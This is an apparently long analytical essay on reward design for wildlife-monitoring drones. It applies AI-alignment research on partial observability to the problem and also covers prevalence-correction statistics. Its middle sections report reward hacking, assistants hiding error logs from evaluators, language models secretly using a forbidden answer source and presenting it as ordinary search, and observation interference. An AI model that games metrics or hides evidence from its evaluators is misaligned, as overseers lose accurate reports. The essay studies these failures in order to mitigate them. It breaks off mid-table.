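*Disturbance-Aware Aerial Robotics for Ethical Wildlife Monitoring* (Osmanovic, Paulsson and Lazebnik, 2026) argues that real-world training data are costly, impractical and ethically difficult to obtain. It instead uses simulated pigeons, jackals and lapwings, four models of animal behavior, and a reward that trades the quality of the view against the risk of disturbance. This is the penalty form of the problem, in which disturbance lowers the reward.

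A simulated jackal runs only when its behaviour model makes it run, so a drone trained in simulation learns to avoid only the triggers in that model. If the modeller made alarm depend only on distance, the drone will learn to keep its distance, but not to avoid casting a shadow over the jackal or climbing hard beside it. More tests in the same simulator would not expose the problem, because they would rest on the same assumption. A policy that works under several different behaviour models is less likely to depend on a quirk of one, but it may still disturb animals in ways that all the models leave out.

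The value of such a policy for real jackals therefore depends on whether someone has measured their reactions to drones, and such measurements are sparse for most species. Cai and colleagues' curve for reef fish is the kind of model a simulator needs, but even they could fit it only to time, not distance.

### Writing the distances into the controller

An engineer can also skip the learning and write the safe distances into the flight-planning software. *Some Problems of Deployment and Navigation of Civilian Aerial Drones* (2021) takes a related approach, steering the drone to minimise a hand-designed measure of how visible it is to the animal. CineWild, by Pueyo and colleagues, is the more developed example. Its controller plans two seconds ahead in steps of 0.4 seconds and keeps updating the plan as the drone and the animal move.

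Users set the distances for each species. For a simulated giraffe, the drone could never come closer than 5 metres, had to stay out of the animal's field of view within 12 metres, and incurred the noise penalty within 20 metres. The penalty grows with the square of how far the drone is inside the 20-metre boundary. Beyond that boundary it falls gradually, to about a sixth of its boundary value at 23.5 metres.

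Pueyo and colleagues compared CineWild with a controller that had no terms for animal welfare and with one that had only a hard limit at 20 metres. All three could zoom. The table gives averages over ten runs of each:

| | CineWild | Hard limit only | No welfare terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from giraffe | 23.5 m | 19.8 m | 10.9 m |
| Time closer than 20 m | 15% | 22% | 100% |
| Time within 1 m of the 20 m boundary | 10% | 91% | – |
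| Average error in viewing angle | 27° | 27° | 11° |

The drone started 13 to 15 metres from the giraffe, so even the hard limit did not keep it outside 20 metres all the time. Once outside, the drone with only a hard limit moved along the boundary, because its controller did not favour 25 metres over 20. There, an error of a metre in its estimate of the giraffe's position could put it too close. CineWild's fading penalty favoured leaving some margin.

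The tests also show problems when a drone starts out already violating a hard constraint. Inside the 20-metre boundary, the controller with only the hard limit had no permitted plan, and its framing was off by up to 300 pixels while it retreated. In a second test, CineWild started inside a tiger's field of view and needed a separate recovery rule, which took 8 to 10.5 seconds to get the drone out and is not guaranteed to work. Real drones will often be in this position, because animals walk towards them or turn their heads.

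The results show that the controller keeps to the distances it is given, but not that those distances are safe. Pueyo and colleagues chose small distances to fit the simulated scenes, and they cite evidence that giraffes respond to drones flying below 60 metres and within 100 metres horizontally. The simulated tiger had a field of view of 37.5 degrees, while a real tiger's exceeds 180. Users can enter larger distances without changing the weights, but the camera then needs a longer focal length to keep the animal the same size in the picture. For a giraffe, increasing the distance from 23.5 to 100 metres would raise the required focal length from 71 to about 300 millimetres.

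CineWild also does not account for the animal's reaction. If a giraffe bolts while the drone is 25 metres away, the controller treats it as a moving subject and tries to keep it in frame. A vigilance score could correct this. The safest approach would let the animals' reactions increase the written minimum distance but never reduce it, so that the drone would not come closer than a biologist had approved, even if the herd looked calm.

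### Meeting the limit without sparing the animals

Training reduces measured disturbance, but a drone can lower the measurement in several ways without disturbing animals any less. It does not need to understand these methods, and can find the easier ones by trying enough flights.

The easiest way for a drone to meet a limit on disturbance is to favour tame animals. Suppose that habituated herds flee on 5 per cent of flights and unhabituated ones on 30 per cent. A drone that makes four flights in five over habituated herds frightens animals on 10 per cent of its flights overall, so it meets a 10 per cent limit even though it disturbs the unhabituated herds at three times that rate. The biologist also gets data mainly about tame zebras, much as researchers following baboons learn most about the individuals that tolerate them. To prevent this, the biologist can choose the herds at random before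 the drone takes off and apply the limit to each kind of herd separately. If the drone cannot film a wild herd within the limit, the data should show a gap there instead of more footage of tame herds.

A drone can also lose sight of the animals it has frightened. Kline and colleagues' score, S, divides by the number of animals detected. If two of five zebras have their heads up, S is 0.4 and the display is red. If those two then run out of the picture, S falls to zero and the display turns green, just when the disturbance is worst. One remedy is to keep dividing by the original five and count each missing zebra as disturbed, which leaves S at 0.4. That will cause false alarms when a zebra walks behind a bush, and it lets the drone improve its score by chasing the missing zebras until they are back in view. The rule should therefore make the drone back away when animals disappear and leave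 finding them to a wider camera or a person on the ground.

Animals can react less to a drone after repeated flights. The University of Oxford (2025) reported that about half of the elephants in one study showed signs of disturbance when they first met a drone, mostly mild ones such as lifting their trunks or pausing. The reactions faded within six minutes and were 70 per cent less likely to recur on later flights. This helps people who study elephants, but it also gives a learning system an incentive to disturb animals early so that they react less later. Suppose that a drone is allowed to disturb a herd on at most 10 per cent of its flights over a season. It could disturb the herd on half of its first 20 flights and on 5 per cent of the next 180, and still meet the limit with an average of 9.5 per cent.

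The elephants may really have been calmer, but video alone cannot distinguish a calm animal from one like the Minnesota bears, whose hearts raced while they barely moved. One precaution would be to cap total flights, however little the animals react. If the limit on disturbance applied to each day rather than the whole season, calm in September could not make up for alarm in June. Biologists could also test the trained drone on a herd that has never encountered a drone, and check heart rates where a few animals already wear monitors.

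The fourth way is to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Kline and colleagues cite an accuracy of 70 per cent for recognising raised heads, but the errors may not be spread evenly over all camera angles. Suppose the software detects 70 per cent of raised heads from the side but only 30 per cent from directly above. If 20 per cent of the zebras raise their heads when the drone is to the side, the software records 14 per cent of the herd as doing so. If the drone alarms them more from above and 40 per cent raise their heads, the software records only 12 per cent. Training would then send the drone overhead, where it disturbs twice as many animals. The software also ignores any animal whose behaviour it cannot classify with confidence, so the drone could lower its score by finding angles from which nervous zebras are hard to classify.

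If engineers know the detection rate at each angle, they can correct for it. For example, a measured disturbance rate of 12 per cent divided by a detection rate of 0.3 gives the true rate of 40 per cent. But they have to measure the detection rate on the trained drone's own flights, because training may have led it to angles that are rare in the original test footage. They can have people label a random sample of frames from those flights, or compare the results with those of a second classifier not used in training. Counting uncertain animals as possibly disturbed also helps. None of these methods works if the animals' alarm isn't visible in the video, because the people labelling the frames will miss it too.

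### Disturbing animals in order to learn

A drone that always stays far from animals can't learn from its own flights how close it could safely come. To learn the distance at which animals become alarmed, it has to alarm some of them or use data from people who have already done so.

Learning from old footage requires no new flights near animals, but the footage is biased by the pilots' choices about which herds to approach. Good pilots keep away from nervous herds, so most close footage shows calm ones. Suppose that half of all herds are calm and flee 5 per cent of the time when a drone comes within 20 metres, while the other half are nervous and flee 45 per cent of the time. If pilots come that close to every calm herd but to only one nervous herd in five, the herds in the close footage will flee about 12 per cent of the time. A drone that approached every herd would make 25 per cent of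 them flee. Correcting this bias requires data on what the pilot saw before deciding whether to approach, and recordings seldom include that.

New test flights at distances chosen randomly within a permitted range avoid this bias. Whether they are justified depends partly on how widely people will use the results. Suppose that 40 test flights frighten 12 herds, and that the results reduce the share of later flights that frighten a herd from 10 per cent to 7 per cent. It would then take 400 later flights to spare as many herds as the tests frightened. A network of reserves that shares its results might make that many flights in a year, but a two-week project will not. Even then, the herds frightened in the tests are not necessarily the ones spared later, so it seems wrong to run such tests over nesting birds or mothers with newborn young just because they would reduce the total number of disturbances.

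The drone can also explore gently by approaching gradually, as Werber and Hatzofe advise for unfamiliar species, and turning back when a few more zebras than usual raise their heads. It will then learn the distance at which zebras become vigilant but not the distance at which they flee, which a monitoring drone doesn't need to know.

A drone that learns from scratch begins with nearly random manoeuvres, and simulation lets it make these without frightening real animals. The penalty weight λ can also converge in simulation, before the first real flight. *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (2025) makes simulated animals more realistic by learning their movements from recorded tracks. Because the equations for animal movement are incomplete, the method treats the missing parts as actions that a simulated animal must learn, and rewards it for staying close to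 the real animal's path. The trained simulator can then predict what animals might do in unrecorded experimental settings.

Those predictions still need evidence about drones. Tracks of zebras that never met a drone don't show how zebras respond to one, and tracks that record only positions may lead researchers to the wrong cause. Ditmer thought that sound was the main reason drones stressed the Minnesota bears, according to Mongabay's *Study finds bears react then habituate to drones* (2019). A simulator trained only on distances would predict the same reaction to a quiet drone as to a loud one at the same distance. Simulation can reduce the number of animals that researchers have to disturb, perhaps by a lot, but they still have to fly a drone near real animals to check whether the simulated ones behave like them.

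## What evaluators reward when they cannot see disturbance

Engineers who cannot define a good measure of disturbance could ask biologists to watch a drone's footage and pick the better flights. The usual way to train a system on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version. The system starts by acting at random. Periodically, a person watches two video clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. A program finds the reward function that best explains the person's choices, and the system trains to maximise that reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

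OpenAI also reports a failure in which a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to hold its hand in front of them, which looked like a grasp on camera. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. This worked because better video could supply the missing information. Better video would not have revealed the Minnesota bears' raised heart rates, because most of the bears barely changed how they moved.

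### From footage to a judged value

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what this kind of training rewards when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. Applied to a drone, their model works as follows:

1. A flight produces a full history, s, which includes the animals' internal state. Its true value, G(s), might be the information gained minus the cost of all disturbance.
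2. The evaluator sees only a recording, O(s). Several histories can produce the same recording.
3. From a recording o, the evaluator forms a belief, B(s | o), which gives a probability to each history that might lie behind it.
4. The judged value of the flight is the average true value under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′),

where the sum runs over all histories s′.

5. Shown two recordings, the evaluator picks the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βD)), where D is its judged value minus that of the second, and β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better-looking one.

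The learning program treats judged values as true ones, as if the evaluator had seen everything. With enough comparisons, it learns G_obs up to a constant. Training therefore favours the policy with the highest average judged value, J_obs, which may not have the highest average true value, J.

The evaluator in this model may care a great deal about stress, because stress lowers G. The evaluator's only mistake is misjudging how much stress occurred.

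### Two flights

Suppose a drone can film a herd from close up or from a distance, and the animals look calm in both recordings.

| | Close flight | Distant flight |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 10 | 6 |
| Hidden stress cost | 8 | 1 |
| True value | 2 | 5 |
| Judged value if calm footage is taken to mean no stress | 10 | 6 |
| Judged value if the evaluator expects the right average cost | 2 | 5 |

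An evaluator who assumes that calm footage means no stress values the close flight at 10 points and the distant one at 6. If β is 0.5, this evaluator picks the close flight about 88 per cent of the time, and the program estimates that it is worth 4 points more than the distant one, when it is actually worth 3 points less. More comparisons would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

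The choice reverses if the evaluator knows that calm close footage comes with an average disturbance cost of 8, and calm distant footage with a cost of 1. The evaluator now values the same recordings at 2 for the close flight and 5 for the distant one. The estimate for the close flight does not have to be exact, because any expected cost above 5 reverses the choice.

However, the right average depends on how the drone chooses its flights. Suppose pilots have approached only relaxed herds, so close flights with calm footage cause an average of 3 points of unseen disturbance. An evaluator who knows this gives the close flight 7 points and correctly prefers it. Training then sends the drone close to every herd, and the average rises to 8. If the evaluator still assumes 3, each close flight gets 5 points too many.

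Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the system's exact policy and reasons perfectly about its effects. They call this case unrealistic. Such an evaluator could rate the policy without watching any footage.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To describe how training goes wrong, Lang and colleagues define two errors for each history. The overestimation error, E⁺, is the amount by which the judged value exceeds the true value, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error, E⁻, is the amount by which the judged value falls short, or zero if it does not. They then compare a policy with a reference policy, using averages over all the histories each one produces:

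| Failure | Error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive inflation | Average E⁺ is higher than for the reference | J_obs is higher |
| Overjustification | Average E⁻ is lower than for the reference | J is lower |

When the evaluator takes calm footage to mean no stress, the close flight shows deceptive inflation relative to the distant one. The close flight has an overestimation error of 8, compared with 1 for the distant flight, and the evaluator judges its value to be 10, compared with 6.

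Their main theorem compares a policy A that is optimal for the judged value but not the true value with a policy B that is optimal for the true value but not the judged value. Relative to B, A must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any history, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, so for any policy

average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J.

A looks better than B but is worse, so J_obs − J is larger for A. The left-hand side must also be larger for A, so A must have a higher average E⁺ or a lower average E⁻. Because A also has a higher J_obs and a lower J, a higher average E⁺ makes it a case of deceptive inflation, and a lower average E⁻ makes it a case of overjustification.

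Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as a difference in evaluation error between policies. A worse policy can look best only if the evaluator's errors favour it by at least as much as it loses in true value. In the example, the close flight is 3 points worse in true value, but the errors favour it by 7, so it appears 4 points better. If the evaluator had overlooked 8 points of stress on both flights, both would have looked too good, but the ranking would have been correct.

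Overjustification is less intuitive because giving an evaluator more accurate information sounds desirable. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

A drone could do something similar by lingering to film calm animals as proof that it has not disturbed them. Suppose that an evaluator knows that herds sometimes bolt just after a clip ends, and is therefore too suspicious of short clips. These figures are also invented:

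| | Leave promptly | Linger over the herd |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 6 | 6 |
| Actual stress cost | 1 | 3 |
| True value | 5 | 3 |
| Stress cost the evaluator expects | 4 | 3 |
| Judged value | 2 | 3 |

Lingering raises the judged value from 2 to 3 and lowers the true value from 5 to 3. The evaluator judges the longer flight correctly, so there is no deceptive inflation, but the drone disturbs the animals more in order to reassure the evaluator. If the evaluator instead took the longer calm footage as proof of no stress, its judged value would be 6, and the flight would show deceptive inflation as well as the added disturbance. Telling evaluators to be more suspicious of calm footage can therefore lead to more disturbance if the drone can reduce their suspicion by staying longer.

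Lang and colleagues tested both failures with a simulated assistant that installs software while the evaluator reads only a log. When the evaluator was not suspicious enough of an empty log, the assistant learned to hide error messages. In another version, where a successful installation left no message, the assistant learned to produce long logs the user did not want if the evaluator was too suspicious of silence. The assistant's behaviour changed at the levels of suspicion the theory predicted, except in four of the settings tested in the second version.

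### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes that a given history always produces the same recording, that the program has unlimited comparisons, and that the evaluator's choices follow the formula above. The evaluator's belief can depend on the recording but not on knowledge of the trained policy. The model also leaves out systems that report on their own performance, such as a drone that reports that the herd was calm.

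Real evaluators are less consistent than the formula implies. Lang and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice, which is plausible, but they do not prove it.

They also assume that the system itself can observe the full state of the world, which a drone without access to heart monitors cannot do. But the proof compares the averages of two policies and doesn't depend on the information either policy uses, so the same conclusion holds for the best policies available to a drone with only a camera.

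The theorem does not show how often the best-looking policy differs from the best one. Most evidence on that comes from language models, and some of it is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers. They reported that training on human feedback made the models more convincing but no more correct. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on a reading task and 18.3 per cent on a programming task.

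But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the original paper's code that may explain much of the original result. After fixing the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They describe their evidence as partial, so the effect may still be real, but the original figures are weak support for it.

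Li and colleagues provide clearer evidence that training can reward a hidden shortcut. They trained three small language models to answer questions by searching, and gave them access to a forbidden source of correct answers. The reward depended on the answer, not on how the model got it. Use of the forbidden source rose from under 1 per cent to between 99.7 and 100 per cent. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, the trained models also presented the answer as the result of an ordinary search.

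In a role-playing task, the largest model's deception rate fell from 69 to 31 per cent, which contradicts the paper's claim that this training drove deception to nearly 100 per cent in all its tasks. The researchers added the forbidden source themselves, so the experiment shows how training affects a model when a shortcut exists, not how common shortcuts are. A drone that gets better footage by flying closer always has a shortcut available.

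Evaluators who discover a shortcut can change what they reward, but training then adapts the system to the new standard. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this evaluator–policy co-adaptation and warns that better oversight can redirect or conceal the original problem. For example, if biologists marked down footage of raised heads, training might favour flying above animals that freeze when disturbed instead of raising their heads.

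### What more labels cannot teach

If the learning program knew what the evaluator believed, it could try to correct for the evaluator's mistakes. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of their software example. The corrected method found the best policy in three, while the ordinary method found it in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the labels were compatible with more than one answer.

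Suppose a motionless bird may be calm or stressed, the two states look identical in every recording, and the evaluator always considers them equally likely. If the evaluator values a flight over a calm bird at 10 and one over a stressed bird at 2, they will rate a flight over a motionless bird at 6, the average. An evaluator with the opposite values would also rate it at 6. Because both evaluators would give the same labels, a system could not learn from any number of them whether to avoid stressing the bird or to try to stress it.

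More generally, Lang and colleagues prove that the labels cannot distinguish G from G + G′ if

Σ B(s | o) G′(s) = 0 for every recording o.

Here G′ is −8 for the calm bird and +8 for the stressed one, which averages to zero. They define the ambiguity as the set of such changes that some reward function could produce. The ambiguity remains even if the program knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly.

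*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes someone who evaluates code samples and never notices a security flaw. The labels then don't indicate whether flaws are good or bad, and a program could infer that they are good. Adding one sample in which the evaluator notices a flaw removes this ambiguity.

Suppose a flight's value is its information plus w times its stress, and the program has to find w. The evaluator sees no stress in the recordings of the two flights, so their scores of 10 and 6 don't help the program find w. Suppose the evaluator then gives a score of 2 to a third clip, which has 10 points of information and 8 points of visible stress. The program can solve 10 + 8w = 2 to get w = −1. It can then work out that the calm-looking close flight is worth only 2, although the evaluator gave it 10.

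That last step works only if the program's input includes the 8 points of stress that the close flight caused. Lang and Forré assume that the program has the true features of every case, but the drone's video alone does not provide them. Footage of panicking birds can train the program to treat stress as bad, but not to identify which motionless birds are stressed. That requires evidence from an instrument other than the camera.

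Letting evaluators see what happens later also helps only with some kinds of disturbance. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback after a simulation has shown the evaluator the consequences of a system's behaviour. This could reveal that a bird abandons its nest an hour after a drone flight, if the simulator can predict it, but not that a bird's heart rate rose without any visible effect.

Sometimes no set of labels would lead to the best policy, whatever the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues construct such a case, and a similar one could arise with birds. Suppose that a drone can do one of three things:

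- film birds that freeze, which are badly stressed but always look calm;
- film relaxed birds, one in twenty of which happens to fly off during the clip;
- deliberately scare birds into flying off.

Filming relaxed birds is best, but they look the same as birds that have frozen in alarm, so an evaluator has to give every calm clip the same score. If calm clips score higher than clips of birds flying off, training favours filming frozen birds, because they never leave. If calm clips score lower, training favours scaring the birds off. If the scores are equal, training doesn't favour relaxed birds, frozen birds or birds flying off.

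### When a helpful assistant hides information

A system can also change what the evaluator sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goals would ever have reason to do this. They define an action as interfering with observation if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person more information.

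Such an assistant often does best by revealing bad news. In one of their examples, it installs software that works half the time, and a person then decides whether to run an experiment worth 1 point if the software works and −2 if it does not. Without a log, the person should not run the experiment, because it would average −0.5. If the assistant turns the log on, the person runs the experiment only when the software works, for an average of 0.5. A drone that reported that it had alarmed a herd would be useful in the same way, because the biologist could discard that footage.

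Emmons and colleagues also find three reasons for an assistant to interfere, all of which benefit the person in their model. One is that the assistant knows something it cannot otherwise communicate. For example, a person may have to choose from a list of software versions without knowing which will work on the computer. If the assistant knows but can only remove versions from the list, it should remove the ones that will not work. If it can tell the person directly, without penalty and without being misunderstood, it no longer needs to hide anything.

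Another reason is to learn what the person wants. The assistant might make one of two similar computers look like a different type, see which the person chooses, and use that preference in later decisions. This is benign in the model because it leads to better decisions for the person, but many people would object to it. The assistant doesn't need to do this if it and the person can communicate freely.

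The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. In another example, a person has to choose between two settings. One is worthless, and the other is worth either 1 or 7 points, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better, so the person expects it to be worth 4. If the person chooses by the same kind of formula as Lang and colleagues' evaluator, with β equal to 1, the average results are

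summary: 4 / (1 + e^(−4)) ≈ 3.93

manual: ½ [1 / (1 + e^(−1)) + 7 / (1 + e^(−7))] ≈ 3.86.

The person does slightly better with less information because the summary avoids the close decision between 0 and 1, which people most often get wrong.

A drone that uploads only frames containing animals may save a biologist hours of work. But unless the biologist knows about this filter and can allow for the missing frames, they may conclude that zebras are far more common than they are. Emmons and colleagues similarly show that a person who knows an assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated, though less certain, beliefs when the assistant interferes with what they observe.

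These results apply to an assistant that shares the person's goals. A drone trained on evaluators' ratings may instead learn to drop frames of alarmed animals because doing so raises its ratings. A drone that shares a biologist's goals also deletes frames, so the biologist has to check which frames are missing to tell the two apart.

### Exploiting, drifting into or sharing a blind spot

A system exploits an evaluator's blind spot when it has learned to get better ratings by using evidence of disturbance that the evaluator lacks. Suppose a drone has a microphone but the evaluators see only silent video. The drone might learn in training to turn its camera away whenever it picks up alarm calls. Engineers could test for this by playing recorded calls to the drone and checking whether the camera turns away. They could also give the evaluators the sound. Lang and colleagues suggest letting evaluators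 question a system about what it has observed, but note that nobody yet knows how to get reliable answers.

Selection can also favour disturbance that evaluators cannot see, even when the system has no information about it. Suppose engineers test 20 versions of a drone's controller, keep the ones with the best-rated footage, make small changes to them and repeat. If closer footage gets better ratings and evaluators cannot see the animals' stress, the drones will come closer. If the average distance falls by 5 per cent a round, it will go from 60 metres to about 36 in ten rounds. This counts as deceptive inflation if it lowers the true value, because the definition refers only to averages, not to what the system knows or intends. Engineers who take the word "deceptive" literally could therefore look for concealment in the software when the fault is in how they selected it.

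Sometimes a system has no more evidence of disturbance than its evaluator does. A biologist might choose a 40-metre route in good faith for a drone that has only a camera, and neither the biologist nor the drone's software could detect that the animals below were stressed. This can happen without any training or selection. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with a person's observations to get the best result, but a drone that passes on every frame can still cause stress that the frames don't show. Questioning the drone or inspecting its software would not reveal that stress either, because the drone never recorded it.

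## How evaluators can still give useful feedback

When neither the drone nor the evaluator has evidence of an animal's stress, the evidence has to come from another instrument. A biologist could fit heart monitors to a few animals, fly the drone over them and ask evaluators to judge from the footage alone whether the animals were disturbed. Comparing these judgements with the heart data would show how often evaluators miss a disturbance, and the biologist could then correct their judgements of other flights.

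### Correcting for missed disturbance

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For drones, let ρ be the true share of flights that disturb the animals. Let α be the share of those flights that evaluators flag, and β the share of harmless flights that they correctly leave unflagged. The share they flag overall is

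f = αρ + (1 − β)(1 − ρ),

where the first term is the disturbances they catch and the second is their false alarms. Solving for ρ gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

ρ = (f + β − 1) / (α + β − 1).

The Minnesota bears suggest a value for α. Their heart rates rose on all 18 flights, but only two flights dramatically changed how a bear moved, so someone judging by movement would have caught 11 per cent. Suppose that evaluators also flag 1 per cent of harmless flights by mistake, and that they flag 5 per cent of flights overall. The true rate is then

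(0.05 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.11 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.10 = 40 per cent.

Out of 1,000 flights, 400 disturb the animals, and evaluators flag 44 of those flights. They also flag 6 of the 600 harmless flights, for a total of 50. Of the 950 flights they don't flag, 356 (37 per cent) disturb the animals.

This estimate is very unstable, because dividing by 0.10 multiplies any error in the flagged rate by ten. Small changes in the other two figures also matter a lot:

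| Flagged rate | Share of disturbances caught | False alarms | Implied true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 1% | 40% |
| 4% | 11% | 1% | 30% |
| 6% | 11% | 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 11% | 3% | 25% |
| 5% | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| 5% | 35% | 1% | 12% |
| 5% | 5% | 1% | 100% |
| 5% | 4% | 1% | 133% (impossible) |

Two flights out of 18 are weak evidence that evaluators catch 11 per cent of disturbances. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 35 per cent, so the true rate of disturbance could be anything from 12 to 100 per cent. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the flights as independent when there were only four bears. The experiment also provides no evidence about false alarms, because every flight raised a bear's heart rate and so none could be flagged by mistake. The 1 per cent false-alarm rate is an assumption.

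Edwards and colleagues give the variance of the estimate when α and β come from a validation study:

[f(1 − f)/n + α(1 − α)ρ²/m + β(1 − β)(1 − ρ)²/r] / (α + β − 1)².

Here n is the number of flights that evaluators judged, and m and r are the numbers of disturbing and harmless flights in the validation study. With n = 1,000, m = 18 and r = 100, the estimate of 40 per cent has a standard error of about 31 percentage points. If evaluators caught 80 per cent of disturbances instead of 11 per cent, the same sample sizes would reduce it to about 5 percentage points.

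A good test can also produce an imprecise estimate if the validation study is small. Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 per cent) tested positive for HIV. The test detected about 94 per cent of infections and gave a negative result for about 97 per cent of uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from one false positive among 32 uninfected people.

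Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) point out in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that the formula often gives negative rates. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* adds that Rogan and Gladen's own confidence interval performs poorly. A Bayesian analysis can keep the rate between 0 and 100 per cent, but it can't make up for missing data. With detection this weak, its estimate will depend heavily on the biologist's prior assumptions.

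If the biologist can choose which flights to monitor, a simpler option is to collect heart data from 118 flights chosen at random. This would estimate the 40 per cent rate directly, with a standard error of about 4.5 points, and the evaluators' judgements would add very little. The correction is therefore most useful for flights over animals without monitors, and it works there only if evaluators miss disturbance about as often as they did in the validation study.

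### Why detection rates may not transfer

The bear flights differed from an ordinary survey. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Do bears get freaked out by airborne drones?*, the researchers programmed the drone to fly to each bear's latest position, and wind limited the flights to about five minutes. The 11 per cent also comes from the bears' movements, not from people watching video. A person might notice a bear raise its head, which a GPS collar would not record, but trees might also block the view.

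Reactions also change from one flight to the next. When Ditmer and colleagues flew over captive bears five times a day in spring, the peak heart rate on the third flight was about 9 beats a minute lower than on the first. If smaller reactions are harder to see, a detection rate measured on the first flight of the day will be too high for the third. The heart data also came late, because the researchers could download them only when they anaesthetised the bears about a year after implanting the monitors. A drone that kept learning during that year would have been flying differently by the time anyone could correct its ratings.

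A biologist cannot simply borrow a detection rate from another species. The eider study, *A colonial-nesting seabird shows no heart-rate response to drone-based population surveys*, found no rise in heart rate, so it contains no disturbances from which to estimate α. It warns against assuming the same result in untested species, and it did not cover the last days of incubation, when the fasting females have used up their fat and may react differently.

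Detection rates can also differ between kinds of flight, as they did between camera angles in the earlier example of raised heads. Suppose evaluators flag 5 per cent of both close and distant flights, but catch 11 per cent of disturbances on close flights and 30 per cent on distant ones. If they also wrongly flag 1 per cent of undisturbed flights of each kind, the true disturbance rates are 40 per cent for close flights and about 14 per cent for distant ones. The biologist therefore needs a separate validation sample for each kind of flight that the drone might learn to fly more often.

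Heart rate is not a perfect reference either, since a bear's heart also races when it runs after food. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* covers estimating prevalence when no test is fully reliable. One common approach combines several imperfect tests and assumes their errors are independent. That assumption may not hold for a heart monitor and a video evaluator, because both are more likely to miss a mild reaction than a strong one.

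### Asking questions that evaluators can answer

An evaluator who can't tell whether a herd is stressed may still be able to tell whether it is behaving differently. To test this, researchers could film a herd with a fixed camera and toss a coin before each clip to decide whether to fly the drone. They would then edit out the drone's sound and shadow and ask evaluators which clips came from flights. Nobody has to judge what counts as disturbance, because the answers can be checked against the flight log.

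The evaluators' accuracy gives a lower bound on interference. If half the clips come from flights, the best possible guesser is right with probability ½(1 + d), where d is the total variation distance between the two kinds of clip. So if evaluators are right a fraction p of the time, d is at least 2p − 1. If they are right on 62 per cent of 400 clips, the estimated minimum is 0.24, or about 0.16 after allowing for sampling error.

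If evaluators do no better than chance, d may still be above zero, because they may have overlooked a difference. A program trained on the same clips might find it, but neither the program nor the evaluators could detect a racing heart that has no visible effect. If engineers trained the drone to make flight clips look like the others, it could learn to cause only the kinds of disturbance that evaluators miss.

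Evaluators can also report early signs of disturbance instead of guessing at outcomes. For example, two people can count how many zebras looked up in the first 20 seconds and compare their answers. Asking whether the herd was disturbed mixes what happened with how much it matters. A biologist can decide separately how much each sign should count, as pilots do when they adjust a vigilance threshold. In the zebra and horse missions that Kline and colleagues reviewed, the animals raised their heads well before they fled, so this approach would probably work for similar herds. It would fail for penguins that stay motionless on their nests.

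Another option is to show evaluators the flight plan instead of the footage. An ecologist who knows about the Minnesota bears can mark down a low pass over a bear, even if the bear looks calm in the footage. Other evaluators could rate how useful the footage is without judging disturbance. The drone then couldn't improve its disturbance rating by making animals look calm, because the ecologist never sees the footage.

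Judging a drone's flight plan requires an ecologist who knows how the species reacts, and for many species nobody does. An autonomous drone also chooses some of its movements in flight and may depart from the plan, so the ecologist should judge both the proposed path and the one it flew, including its speed and sudden climbs. Training the drone only on judgments of its plans would repeat the ecologist's mistakes. If the ecologist wrongly believed that only height mattered, the drone would not learn to avoid flying fast.

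### Modelling what the evaluator believed

Engineers could instead keep the evaluators' scores and work out what each evaluator thought had happened. Lang and colleagues treated a belief as a probability for every possible history of a flight. Lang and Forré consider that unrealistic and assume people think in terms of features, such as how much information a flight gathered or how alarmed the animals were. A flight's true value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its worth to the evaluator. The evaluator's score is the same sum, but uses the features the evaluator believes the flight had.

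In one example, a child scores four stories, and the features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The program has data on how much of each feature the child perceived in each story, so it can solve four equations for the four unknown worths the child gives these features. From scores of −3, 1, 0 and 4, it calculates that the child gives non-linear storytelling a worth of 2, scariness 1, moral lessons −1 and rule-breaking −2. It can then predict the child's score for a story the child has never heard.

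The same method works for drone footage only if evaluators sometimes recognise hidden stress. The table gives invented scores for three clips, along with each clip's features as the evaluator perceives them.

| Clip | Information | Visible alarm | Hidden stress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
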